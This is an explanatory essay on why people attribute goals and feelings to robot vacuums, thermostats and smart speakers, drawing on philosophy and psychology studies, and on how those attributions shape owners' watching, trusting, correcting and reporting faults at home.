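# Why people attribute intentions to household machines, and how this affects their oversight of them

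## Household machines, the minds people see in them, and what oversight means at home

Mind attribution is treating or describing something as having mental states such as goals, beliefs or feelings. People do this with each other, with pets and with household machines. They may say, for example, that a robot vacuum "wants" to get under the sofa or that a smart speaker is "ignoring" someone. When applied to machines or pets, mind attribution is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing any human characteristic to something that is not human. Household machines also need looking after, because vacuums jam, speakers mishear and heating fails. How owners explain a machine's behavior can affect how they respond to it.

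If a robot vacuum from the early 2000s stops on the same fringed rug three evenings in a row, its owner might say that it loves the rug, panics when the tassels catch it, and then gives up and sulks.

An engineer would describe the same evenings differently. Jones and Mass's *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, an early patent for the Roomba vacuum, describes what the robot does when something such as the rug's tassels stalls its brush motor. A counter rises for as long as the stall lasts, and at 600, or about one second of constant stall, the program starts an escape routine. One such routine cuts power to the brush, turns the robot sharply at one, four and seven seconds, and restarts the brush at thirteen. Each episode also adds 50 to 90 points to a second counter, which loses a point every second. If that counter reaches its ceiling, the robot shuts down.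 The engineers themselves called the sharp turns "panic" behaviours. The chip's 256 bytes of working memory hold data such as the average distance between bumps and the current motor commands, but not the rug's location, so nothing keeps the robot off the rug the next day.

The two descriptions lead to different expectations. If the robot loved the rug, it should seek the rug out, even after someone moves the rug to another room. If the engineer is right, any fringe would cause the same behavior, and tucking the tassels under would stop it.

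### How simple devices select their next action

A basic thermostat has one rule. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a version that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

The first Roomba, which went on sale in 2002, ran a simple program. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, its co-inventor, Jones (2020), reduces the program to two behaviours. "Cruise" constantly signals the motors to drive forward and uses no sensors. "Escape" sends a signal only when a switch in the bumper closes. The robot then spins right if the bump was on the left, left if it was on the right, and in an arbitrary direction if both switches close. When Cruise and Escape send commands at the same moment, code called an arbiter lets Escape's command through because it has higher priority.

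In its patented design, the real product can also start with a spiral. It turns to a partly random heading after a bump and occasionally follows a wall for a few metres, which helps it find the doorway into the next room. Jones and Mass estimated that a randomly moving robot needs about five times as long as one moving in orderly rows to be reasonably sure of covering 98 per cent of an empty room. But moving in rows requires the robot to track its own position, and Jones says the sensors for that would have added more than $1,000 to the cost around 2000.

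A mapping vacuum has such sensors, usually a camera or a rotating laser. Its program estimates where the robot is, marks each patch of floor on a stored map as covered, uncovered or blocked, and plots a route to an uncovered patch. If someone puts a chair in the way, the program plots another route. iRobot switched to this method in 2015 with the Roomba 980.

A command-based smart speaker works through a chain of matches. A detector scores incoming sound for its likeness to one wake word. Above a certain score the speaker records what follows, and software, usually on the company's servers, turns the recording into text, sorts the text into one of a fixed list of requests ("set a timer"), and picks out details ("ten minutes"). Then the routine for that request runs. If no request matches, the speaker plays a stock apology. If a running tap keeps the wake word below the required score, nothing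 happens at all, and the person in the kitchen may take the silence for a snub. (Speakers and robots that run on large language models select their actions in another way.)

### Perceived agency and perceived experience

When people credit something with a mind, they can be crediting it with quite different things. The best-known evidence is an online survey by the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), published as *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Respondents completed 2,399 questionnaires. In each one, they compared every possible pair of 13 characters on a single question, such as who is more able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and one machine, a sociable research robot called Kismet.

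The researchers then looked at which of 18 mental capacities rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they named Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, consciousness and joy. The second, which they named Agency, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and recognising emotions. Perceived agency therefore means being seen as able to plan, decide and act on purpose, and perceived experience means being seen as able to feel. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

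Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and Agency for only 8 per cent, but Agency is still worth having as a second dimension because of its link to moral judgment. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. If this carries over to machines at home, an owner who attributes agency to a vacuum cleaner will be readier to blame it, and one who attributes experience to it will be slower to do anything that might hurt it.

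That condition is uncertain because the survey included no household appliances. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* records that respondents judged photos and short written descriptions, so nobody rated a machine they had lived with.

"Desire" fell under Experience and "planning" under Agency, but the everyday word "wants" covers both. An owner who says that a robot vacuum wants to get under the sofa may mean that it is heading there on purpose, that it feels some pull towards the place, or neither. People can say that a clock or a car has a mind of its own while knowing that it lacks what a real mind would need (Theriault and Young, 2014), so a listener cannot tell from the words alone what the speaker believes.

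### When a goal is worth attributing

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) asked whether it is ever correct to say that a machine wants something. He approached this through three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Those taking the design stance assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Those taking the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. People predict each other this way, and Dennett argued that it also works on animals, chess computers and, modestly, thermostats.

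An obvious worry about predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires is that the method works on everything. Dennett raised this worry himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it will stay put, and it does. But everybody already knew that it would, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. An attribution has to yield correct predictions that people could not easily have made without it.

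McCarthy, who had to build and repair such systems, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was defending the idea partly to provoke.

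His better example is the heating in his own house. When the upstairs became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Each question identified a component to check. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. Although the fault was mechanical, talking about beliefs was a reasonable way to organise the search for it.

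Another philosopher, Bennett (1993), thought it was a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to thermostats at all. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposed a "unity condition" for such explanations. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to those episodes, but each is the sort of thing that brings the animal food, so Bennett argued that the goal helps explain its behavior.

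Together these arguments give a workable test. **Attributing a goal to a device is warranted when it predicts the device's behaviour better than a simple account of the mechanism does.** A simple account is one that someone could give any owner in a sentence or two. Without that standard, the answer would depend on what each observer knew, which Dennett rejected. An engineer with the full program could predict the device better than anyone reasoning from its goals, while an owner who knows nothing about the mechanism might find it useful to attribute "beliefs" even to a thermostat.

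In the survey's terms, passing the test is evidence of agency but not of experience, so it doesn't show that a machine has feelings. McCarthy advised ascribing mental qualities one at a time instead of grouping them as "a mind", and he thought that machines could behave intelligently without anything like love or hate. Dennett, in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), held that some computers are undeniably intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious.

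The thermostat fails the test, since its one rule is enough to predict what it does. Thinking of it as having a goal can even mislead. A person who wants a room much warmer will try harder than one who wants it slightly warmer, so an owner in a hurry who expects the same of the thermostat may turn the dial far past the temperature they want. With a plain on-off furnace, this doesn't warm the room any faster and leaves it too hot. The bump-and-turn vacuum fails too, because "it drives until it hits something and then turns" covers nearly all that an owner sees. "It is ignoring me" fails for the smart speaker, because it suggests repeating the command more firmly, when turning off a noisy tap would help more.

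Attributing a goal to a mapping vacuum helps people predict what it will do. Someone who thinks "it is trying to get to the part of the hall it missed" can correctly predict that the robot will go round a chair, take a different door, or come back after charging. No one-line rule about bumps and turns predicts all of that. There is still no support for saying that the robot "hates being shut out of the bedroom".

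### Over-attribution and under-attribution

The test can reveal two opposite errors. Over-attribution is crediting a device with goals, understanding or feelings that its workings do not support. People regularly told Jones what the Roomba was thinking, and credited it with intentions and intricate plans "that are neither present nor necessary". Under-attribution is failing to credit a device with the goal pursuit, learning or independent action that it does have. Whether a remark is an error depends on the machine. "It's looking for the bits it missed" is over-attribution if said of a 2002 Roomba, but true of a mapping one.

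Owners have help in making these errors. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, separate the human-like qualities that users perceive in a robot from those that developers build into it, and note that people can anthropomorphise machines with hardly any built in. A flat disc with a brush is a good example. A maker can encourage the habit with words alone. iRobot wrote in *Cleaning Pattern*, a page of an owner's manual, that the Roomba "calculates the optimal cleaning path as it cleans", and then listed spiralling, wall following and room crossing, much the same behaviours that Jones and Mass had described as a mixture of set routines and random turns. Even a writer explaining the mechanism can attribute beliefs to the machine. HowStuffWorks' *Roomba Navigation* describes the bumper and sensors accurately, but then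 has the robot "believe" that it has reached the edge of the room when it hits an obstacle.

Under-attribution is easy when a new machine looks like the old one. Leswing (2015), in *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls*, called the 980 the line's biggest upgrade in over a decade and the first Roomba that could connect to the internet. But it was still round and still ran into things. An owner who had spent years with an earlier Roomba could easily keep the same mental model, or idea of how the device works and what it will do.

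The same person can make both errors about one device. For example, the owner of a mapping vacuum might feel a little guilty about shutting it out of the bedroom because it "looks so disappointed", and also assume that it moves around at random until the battery runs down. Nothing in the robot's workings supports the idea that it has feelings. The owner also doesn't realize that it stores a floor plan, and so will never think to check, correct or delete the plan. Correcting one error would not correct the other, and a general warning against treating machines as people might well lead the owner to underestimate the robot even more.

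### What oversight means at home

Household oversight is what owners do to keep a device in check. It has four parts:

- **Watching:** noticing what the device does, and especially when it does something wrong.
- **Trusting to the right degree:** relying on the device for a given task about as much as its record at that task deserves.
- **Stepping in:** correcting it, restricting where or when it runs, or switching it off.
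- **Reporting:** telling someone who can fix the fault, whether a repairer, the seller, the manufacturer or a regulator.

McCarthy's heating story includes all four. Someone noticed that the upstairs was too hot. The household stopped trusting the controls and asked which of them was wrong. They shut the whole system down until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. They also called a plumber, who had to come twice. The system didn't help with any of this, because it couldn't detect that its command to close the valve had failed, let alone report it.

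Much of what researchers know about how people supervise automation comes from studying pilots, control-room staff and other trained operators, whose situation is very different from a vacuum owner's. An airline pilot has practised handling failures in a simulator, is assigned to monitor the aircraft for a set period, and must report certain faults afterwards. The owner of a robot vacuum has no training beyond a manual they may not have read. Nobody is assigned to watch the machine, and it often runs while everyone is out. In a shared home, one person may have set it up, another may use it, and a third may find it stuck on the rug. Nobody has to report faults either. An owner who tucks the rug's tassels under has solved the problem for that household, but the manufacturer may never hear about it.

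## How movement makes a cleaning robot look purposeful

A basic robot vacuum has no face or voice, so its owner judges it mostly by how it moves. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that movement alone can make people see intentions in plain objects. The evidence comes from laboratory studies and online surveys in which people watched films or short demonstrations, not from owners living with their own machines.

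### Shapes that fight, flee and chase

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The cardboard shapes move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 women students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The others all wrote about living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story.

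In a second group, 35 of 36 students described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it. That is weaker evidence, because the researchers had told this group to treat the shapes as people.

The paper's account of which movements led to which interpretations is more useful for understanding a vacuum. Self-started movement mattered a great deal. When a shape and the door moved together, viewers always saw the shape pushing or pulling the door. Heider and Simmel's explanation was that only the shapes looked like possible sources of movement, because they constantly moved by themselves and the door never did.

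Which shape seemed to act on the other depended on the timing of their movements. When the large triangle rushed up to the small one and stopped, and the small one immediately moved off in the same direction, viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one. A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards, and to them the small triangle appeared to hit the large one. Most viewers also saw a pursuit and an escape, without any contact, when the large triangle kept approaching the disc and the disc kept darting away just before it arrived.

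Two shapes moving in single file were more ambiguous, because the one behind could be chasing or the one in front could be leading. After watching the large triangle win a fight, nearly everyone who saw the film forwards thought it was chasing the other two. Of the nine people who gave a clear interpretation when the film ran backwards, four saw a chase and five saw the large triangle leading the others. A vacuum that trails someone down a hall could likewise seem to be chasing them or following their lead, even if it just happens to be going the same way.

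The motives viewers inferred depended even more on the surroundings. Because a fight was going on outside, most viewers thought the disc entered the house to hide. Heider and Simmel wrote, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". If they were right, an owner's idea of what the vacuum wants comes partly from the furniture around it and what it did a minute earlier.

### Turns with and without a visible cause

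Most robot vacuums move alone. In *Motion, context and animacy*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2001) studied how little a single object needs to do to look alive. They showed people a white circle crossing a dark screen for three-quarters of a second. It moved steadily except for one abrupt change of speed or direction. Viewers rated how alive it looked from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose with the size of the turn and the amount of acceleration.

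The screen also contained a white rectangle, and its position made a large difference. If the circle turned at the moment it reached the rectangle, viewers tended not to see the turn as intentional, even when no real bounce would produce the new path. If the circle turned and then headed straight for the rectangle, they tended to give it high ratings.

Tremoulet and Feldman found further support for this in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006), where they placed a stationary dot near the moving object's route. The object looked more alive when the dot lay on its path, apparently because it seemed to be reacting to the dot. It looked less alive when a collision seemed to explain its movement, whether the thing it hit was still or moving.

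For a vacuum, this suggests that a bump should weaken the impression of purpose if the owner sees it. A turn at a bare wall has an obvious cause, but there is no visible cause when the robot turns at a chair leg behind a long tablecloth, or at the top of the stairs, where it touches nothing. (Avoiding falls down stairs was the most intelligent thing the first Roomba did, according to AI100's *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*.) If the robot happens to face a pile of crumbs after a turn, its movement also resembles the circle's highly rated movement. This is an inference from dots on a screen, but it would explain why a robot that turns at random can seem to have decided where to go.

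### Movement at a human pace

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) proposes that things seem to have more of a mind when they move at about the speed people do. In the first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock on their speed and on how much of a mind they seemed to have. The further something's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three samples.

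People already have beliefs about dogs and sloths, so the second study used unfamiliar things and varied their speed directly. Sixty-three students watched nine films of robots, toy figures and an animation. One robot hammered in a nail, and another found its way through a furnished apartment. Each film ran at a slow, medium or fast speed, with the medium speed roughly matching the rhythm of human walking. The students rated how conscious, intelligent and thoughtful each thing seemed and how intentional its behavior looked. Overall, scores were highest at the medium speed and lowest at the fast speed.

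Changing the playback speed also changes how smooth a movement looks and how long the film lasts. A later study avoided both problems. Ninety-four students watched a purple blob ooze down a city street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. Only the speed of the people in the background differed between versions. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people matched its pace, though the effect was small and statistically borderline. If the effect holds in homes, a robot vacuum might look more purposeful beside a crawling baby than beside running children.

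The speed effect may also have a simpler explanation. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) showed participants videos of people walking slowly, normally or fast. They concluded that viewers may simply think better of people who move at a normal speed, without seeing more mind in them. Ratings of a robot as "intelligent" might also reflect approval, because the word is a compliment as well as a description of a mind. This makes speed a less reliable cue than self-started movement or an unexplained turn.

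### Experiments with vacuum cleaners

In *Perception of Affect Elicited by Robot Motion* (2010), Saerbeck and Bartneck had eighteen adults each watch a real Roomba drive a loop around a room and past their seat. It drove the loop in nine ways, combining three levels of acceleration with three levels of curvature, or how tightly it turned. The adults also watched the iCat, a cat-shaped tabletop robot, turn its head towards two objects in nine ways while its face stayed neutral. After each demonstration, they filled in two questionnaires about the emotion they saw.

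Acceleration had a very strong effect on how excited or calm the robots seemed. By itself, it had no effect on how pleasant their mood seemed, which depended on curvature and on how curvature combined with acceleration. Whether the robot was a disc or a cat made no overall difference to any of the ratings. When the Roomba did the same task with the same curvature but with high instead of low acceleration, people's descriptions changed from "careful" and "moving like a cat that wants attention" to "stressed" and "aggressive; guarding an area".

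Filling in an emotion questionnaire 18 times probably led participants to look for emotions. But many of their comments were spontaneous, and in the final interview all but one said that the robots clearly had different emotions or moods.

Heather Knight's laboratory gave a different vacuum, a Neato Botvac, three characters from *Snow White*. Oregon State University's *Robot vacuum cleaner conveys Seven Dwarf personalities by movement alone* (2020) describes how each one moved:

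- **Happy** approached people smoothly at a moderate speed.
- **Sleepy** also approached them, but with delays and slower acceleration.
- **Grumpy** avoided people and moved erratically at varying speeds.

Participants didn't know which characters the researchers had in mind. They rated Grumpy the least polite and least friendly, and Happy the friendliest and most intelligent. Happy and Sleepy tied for politeness, with scores only just above neutral.

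The title overstates this a little, since rating a robot as unfriendly is easier than recognising it as Grumpy. The characters also differed in several ways at once, so Grumpy might have seemed unfriendly because it kept away from people, because it moved jerkily, or both. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

Designers have also started with the character people want and then chosen movements to express it. For *Robot Vacuum Cleaner Personality and Behavior* (2010), Hendriks, Meerbeek and colleagues interviewed six likely early buyers about 30 personality traits. All six wanted a vacuum that was calm, efficient and systematic. The researchers then asked actors to play such a vacuum, with macaroni as dirt. One actor cleaned a dirty spot with slow, firm, repeated strokes, which the team recorded as slow, regular,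 tense movement over a small area. They used descriptions like this to design the robot's behavior.

The researchers made a five-minute video of a cardboard box cleaning a laboratory furnished as a living room, after working out its movements with a Roomba steered by joystick. Of 15 viewers, 12 agreed that the robot was calm, 12 agreed that it was systematic, and three said that it felt as if it was alive. But the robot also used designed sounds and lights, so these impressions can't be attributed to movement alone. The researchers also had no video of a nervous or careless robot for comparison. And viewers who agreed that the robot was systematic may have been describing its orderly cleaning rather than judging its personality.

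Orderly movement can also make a vacuum seem more competent. IEEE Spectrum's *How To Give Robot Vacuums a Personality (And Why It Matters)* compared the Roomba's pseudo-random path with the straight lines of the Neato XV-11, and reported that the Neato "just seems smarter to people", whether or not it cleaned better. This was a journalist's observation, not an experiment, but it suggests that movement could make a robot look alive without making it look intelligent. The abrupt turns that made Tremoulet and Feldman's circle look alive also make a Roomba's route look aimless.

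### Abilities and appearance

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, asked 160 people to each watch one of five online videos of robots that differed in appearance and behaviour. Four showed robots made by Boston Dynamics, either the dog-like Spot or the human-shaped Atlas. In two of these, a person hit the robot or otherwise interfered with it during a task. The fifth video showed a Roomba.

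Viewers saw more of a mind in Spot than in Atlas, even though Atlas has a more human shape. Spot scored 3.76 for agency on a seven-point scale, and Atlas scored 3.09. For experience, the scores were 2.06 and 1.57. The researchers suggested that unexpected abilities, such as Spot opening a door, mattered more than a human-like body.

The study can't fully separate the effects of ability and appearance, because Spot and Atlas differ in both, and a dog's shape has strong associations of its own. Viewers rated Spot as more conscious in the video where nobody interfered with it than in the one where it was mistreated. Both videos showed the same robot, so appearance can't explain the difference, but the mistreatment might. Appearance also seemed to affect sympathy, since people thought the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the mistreated Spot.

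The researchers left the Roomba out of these comparisons, so the results don't show how much agency people saw in it. However, people associated robots with less discomfort after watching the Roomba video (3.13 out of 9) than after watching videos of Spot (4.64) or Atlas (4.22).

Even Spot scored near the bottom of the scale for experience, so a remark about a Roomba "guarding an area" may be just a vivid description of its movement.

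### A bump-and-turn path that looks like searching

Suppose an early Roomba drives under a dining table with the chairs pushed in and a long tablecloth on it. Following its bump-and-turn rule, it hits a chair leg and turns, then crosses to another leg and turns again. After several more bumps, it comes out between two chairs and runs straight towards some crumbs by the door.

A cleaning robot moves by itself, turns at chair legs the owner can't see, and then heads straight for a target. To the owner, the turns have no visible cause, and the robot looks as though it was searching for the crumbs, or at least for a way out.

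Searching normally means looking for something, keeping track of where one has looked, and stopping when one finds it. Some of the predictions that follow from this are correct:

| Situation | If the robot is searching | If it follows the bump-and-turn rule |
|---|---|---|
| A chair blocks its way | It tries another direction | It tries another direction |
| It has plenty of time in an open room | It reaches nearly all of the floor | It reaches nearly all of the floor, with many repeats |
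| It has just failed to get through a gap | It tries a different gap | It may try the same gap again |
| Someone moves the crumbs while it approaches | It changes course | It keeps going straight |
| It reaches the crumbs | It stops or lingers | It drives over them and carries on |

The first two predictions succeed because the engineers wanted the robot to reach the whole floor, and a good searcher would do that too. The others fail because they require a memory or a target, and the rule includes neither. (A vacuum with a dirt sensor might linger at the crumbs.)

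A robot that doesn't remember its failed attempts takes longer, on average, to get out from under a table. If there are six possible headings and only one leads out, a robot that remembered its failures would need 3.5 attempts on average and never more than six. One that picks a heading at random each time would need six on average, and the chance that it would still be stuck after ten is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. Real headings are not this neatly random, but the difference still matters in practice, because an owner who thinks the robot is searching may leave it to find its own way out, while one who knows that it doesn't remember failed attempts will pull out a chair.

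A mapping vacuum searches for floor it hasn't cleaned, but an owner who says "it's looking for the crumbs" is wrong if the robot can't detect crumbs. The owner can check by moving the crumbs and watching whether the robot changes course.

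## How speech makes a smart speaker seem like someone

A smart speaker talks but stays in one place, so it lacks the movement that makes a robot vacuum look purposeful. Researchers have studied talking devices in homes, in laboratories and online, though the home studies are small and mostly followed older people who live alone.

### The cues in an ordinary exchange

Suppose a woman says "Good morning, Alexa" and a voice wishes her good morning by name. A command-based speaker needs only a stock reply with a slot for her name to do this. But a voice, a name and a reply when spoken to normally come from a person.

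For *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None of them had used a voice assistant before, and six lived alone. The researchers interviewed them four times, collected short daily reports by phone and read their command logs.

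Alexa seemed clearly more like a person when it responded to what people said. One woman thought of it as an object while it sat idle and as a person while she was talking to it and it was answering. Two others tried its "chat" feature and found that it kept asking questions without responding to what they said. One of them then called it an object, and the other said the chat was like talking to a program.

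Names mattered too. One woman loved hearing the speaker say her name and explained, "Don't just talk to me, acknowledge me". Owners also have to say the speaker's name before every request, which a kettle doesn't require. One participant wanted to add a male voice because it would be like having a different friend.

Speakers also call themselves "I" and apologise when they can't match a request. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, 2021) found that voice assistants' replies are ambiguous about whether they come from a human, and concluded that this leads users to personify and gender the assistants. An apology may strengthen the effect. *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) cites earlier work in which adults anthropomorphised robots that apologised after an error, but not machines that only made technical errors such as typos.

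Memory is a more complicated cue because a speaker has some kinds and lacks others. For *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave Echo Dots to 13 people who lived alone, with an average age of 76, and interviewed them after eight weeks. Eight liked it when the device used their name, remembered a routine or made a suggestion based on what they had done before. One said the device felt more "alive" when it recognised that someone was there. But the device didn't keep track of a conversation. The paper's title comes from a participant who wanted to keep talking after a personal greeting but couldn't.

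"It remembers me" is partly true of a smart speaker that stores names, lists and reminders but not the sentence before last. An owner who sees it remember a name could easily expect it to remember the conversation too.

Makers include many of these cues on purpose. Pradhan and colleagues quote industry guidelines that tell designers to create a persona for a voice assistant, on the grounds that users will imagine one anyway. Makers also have a commercial reason to do this well. Zewe's *Hey, Alexa! Are you trustworthy?* reports that researchers at MIT's Media Lab found families thought a voice device was more competent and emotionally engaging when it showed humanlike social behaviours.

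### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people apply the rules of social life to computers automatically, without any of this encouragement. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the reasoning behind it. For nearly all of human history, anything that praised someone or answered back was alive, and usually human. People evolved fast, unreflective responses to such behaviour, and a computer that behaves similarly triggers them. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves summarised the rule as "When in doubt, treat it as human" (quoted in Etzrodt, 2021).

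On this view, someone can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings. Nass and colleagues used "anthropomorphism" only for the conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics, a belief they thought took effort to sustain. They expected everyone to respond automatically, including people who knew a lot about computers.

The best-known experiment by Nass and colleagues, from 1994, relies on people's habit of judging someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. A desktop computer showed Stanford students 20 facts about American culture and then tested them with 12 questions. It told every student that eight answers were right, and it praised its own teaching. The students then rated the sessions for qualities such as competence and friendliness. Ten of them typed their ratings into the same computer, and ten used an identical one in another room.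 The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

The result was striking because the computer had no voice, face or name, and called itself "this computer" instead of "I". *Talking body* describes other experiments with similar results, in which people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

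Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same computer or on the other one, and the ratings varied about equally in both groups.

Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect fades with familiarity. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly typed documents and email, and a computer that commented on their performance was a novelty. Some studies of newer machines fit this explanation. When people chatted with the same chatbot over three weeks, their ratings of its likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation.

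But the replication can't show that familiarity was the cause, because it measured only one old technology at one moment. The original study had ten people in each group, so the difference it found may also have been partly luck. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people were polite in both rooms because they now assume that all computers share data. Both new averages are close to the original "polite" score, which fits this explanation, but comparing scores across 28 years and two countries is risky.

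The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that everybody responds this way to any computer, but it is much weaker evidence about smart speakers, which have a voice, have a name and call themselves "I". The experimenters deliberately left out all three features. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. But *One size fits all?* reports that people did not show robots the consideration they show other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

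*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revised version of the theory that may fit both sets of results. According to this version, people who use a technology a lot gradually develop separate social habits for it. An owner might then thank a speaker every evening out of a habit specific to speakers, and never think of thanking a laptop.

### Echo owners who switch between "she" and "it"

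The words owners use for a speaker can show how they see it. Purington and colleagues (2017) studied a small number of customer reviews of the Echo and counted a reviewer as personifying the device if the review called it "Alexa", "she" or "her". Reviewers used personal pronouns and object pronouns such as "it" about equally often. Pradhan and colleagues report that personification was more common among reviewers who shared a home with others and among those who used the device sociably, for instance describing it as a friend.

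Pradhan and colleagues' interviews show why pronouns are a rough measure of how much people see a smart speaker as someone. All seven participants called Alexa "she" at some point, but one did so because saying the name would have woken the device. Another said "she worked fine" about a machine that had stopped responding the day before. Someone telling a funny story about something Alexa had said might well call it "it" partway through.

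Five of the seven also said "please" or "thank you" to the device. One of them put this down to her upbringing, since her mother had always taught her to say thank you. That sounds like the automatic politeness Nass described, and it appeared in homes, with a device that talks. Pradhan and colleagues doubted that such behaviour was entirely mindless. They thought that people were drawing on what they know about conversation, and that a device which returns a greeting brings this knowledge to mind. (Whether such talk expresses a real belief is a separate question.)

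Participants' views also changed over the three weeks. One went from calling Alexa "company" to comparing it with a program, and another from calling it a companion to calling it "a good object to have". But a woman who had felt odd talking to a machine came to call it an invisible friend, and one who had felt silly was soon wishing it good morning. These changes suggest that familiarity does not always weaken social responses, and that what a person wants from a speaker matters as well as how long they have had it. However, seven people are too few to be sure, and the daily phone calls may have kept the device on their minds.

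Loneliness was one such reason. A widowed or formerly married woman said goodnight to her neighbours in the lobby every evening, but she still liked hearing it from Alexa at bedtime because she missed having someone at home to say it. Purington and colleagues found that people in shared homes personify Alexa more, but living alone may also encourage it, for a different reason.

Tang and colleagues' participants felt less warmly about the device, although all of them lived alone. All 13 described it mainly as a useful tool, and 12 said that it hadn't changed how socially connected they felt. Yet 12 appreciated having it around. One liked coming in and saying hello to it, and called such exchanges "signs of life".

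Expecting a smart speaker to understand as a person would can cause problems, as a small example from the same study shows. One woman told hers to cancel her alarm and found that it had deleted the recurring alarm altogether. A person would probably have known what she meant. She learned to say "turn off the alarm" instead. She also used an alarm to remind her to take her medicine, so a mistake like this could have made her miss a dose.

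### What children believe about Alexa and Roomba

Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 in a small university town in the north-eastern United States, mostly at a museum or in a laboratory. Each child watched three videos of about 20 seconds each. One showed a Roomba moving around a bedroom and turning at furniture, another showed Alexa answering a man's questions, and the third showed Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a head, arms and legs, reciting lines from a film. The children then answered questions such as whether each machine could think, feel pain or get upset, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

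| Average rating by the children | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a mind (0 to 3) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Not okay to hit or yell at (0 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Like a computer (0) or like a person (5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

Children saw more of a mind in Alexa than in the Roomba, and about as much as in Nao. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers scored each machine on the questions that grouped together for that machine. The Roomba's score covers only thinking and knowing good from bad, while Alexa's also covers being scared and getting upset.

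The Roomba averaged only 0.35 for physical and emotional experiences such as pain, hunger and fear. Alexa's score was not reliably different, and Nao scored 0.83. Children who thought Alexa got upset tended to be the ones who thought it had a mind, not the ones who thought it could feel pain or hunger. With the Roomba, children's answers about feelings went together with their answers about pain and hunger. The children apparently took speech as a sign of a thinker without a body, and movement as a sign of something more like an animal.

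All these scores are low, and the average for Alexa's mind is close to "a little bit". In Duke University's account of the study, a co-author says that children "think that the Alexa has emotions, too", but that is true only of some children.

Moral treatment was the exception, because children thought it was wrong to hit or yell at any of the three machines, even the Roomba, which they hardly credited with feelings. Some were protecting property, like the 10-year-old who said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, but another said that the robot would feel really sad. A parent who hears a child say "don't hit it" can't tell whether the child is worried about damage or about the robot's feelings.

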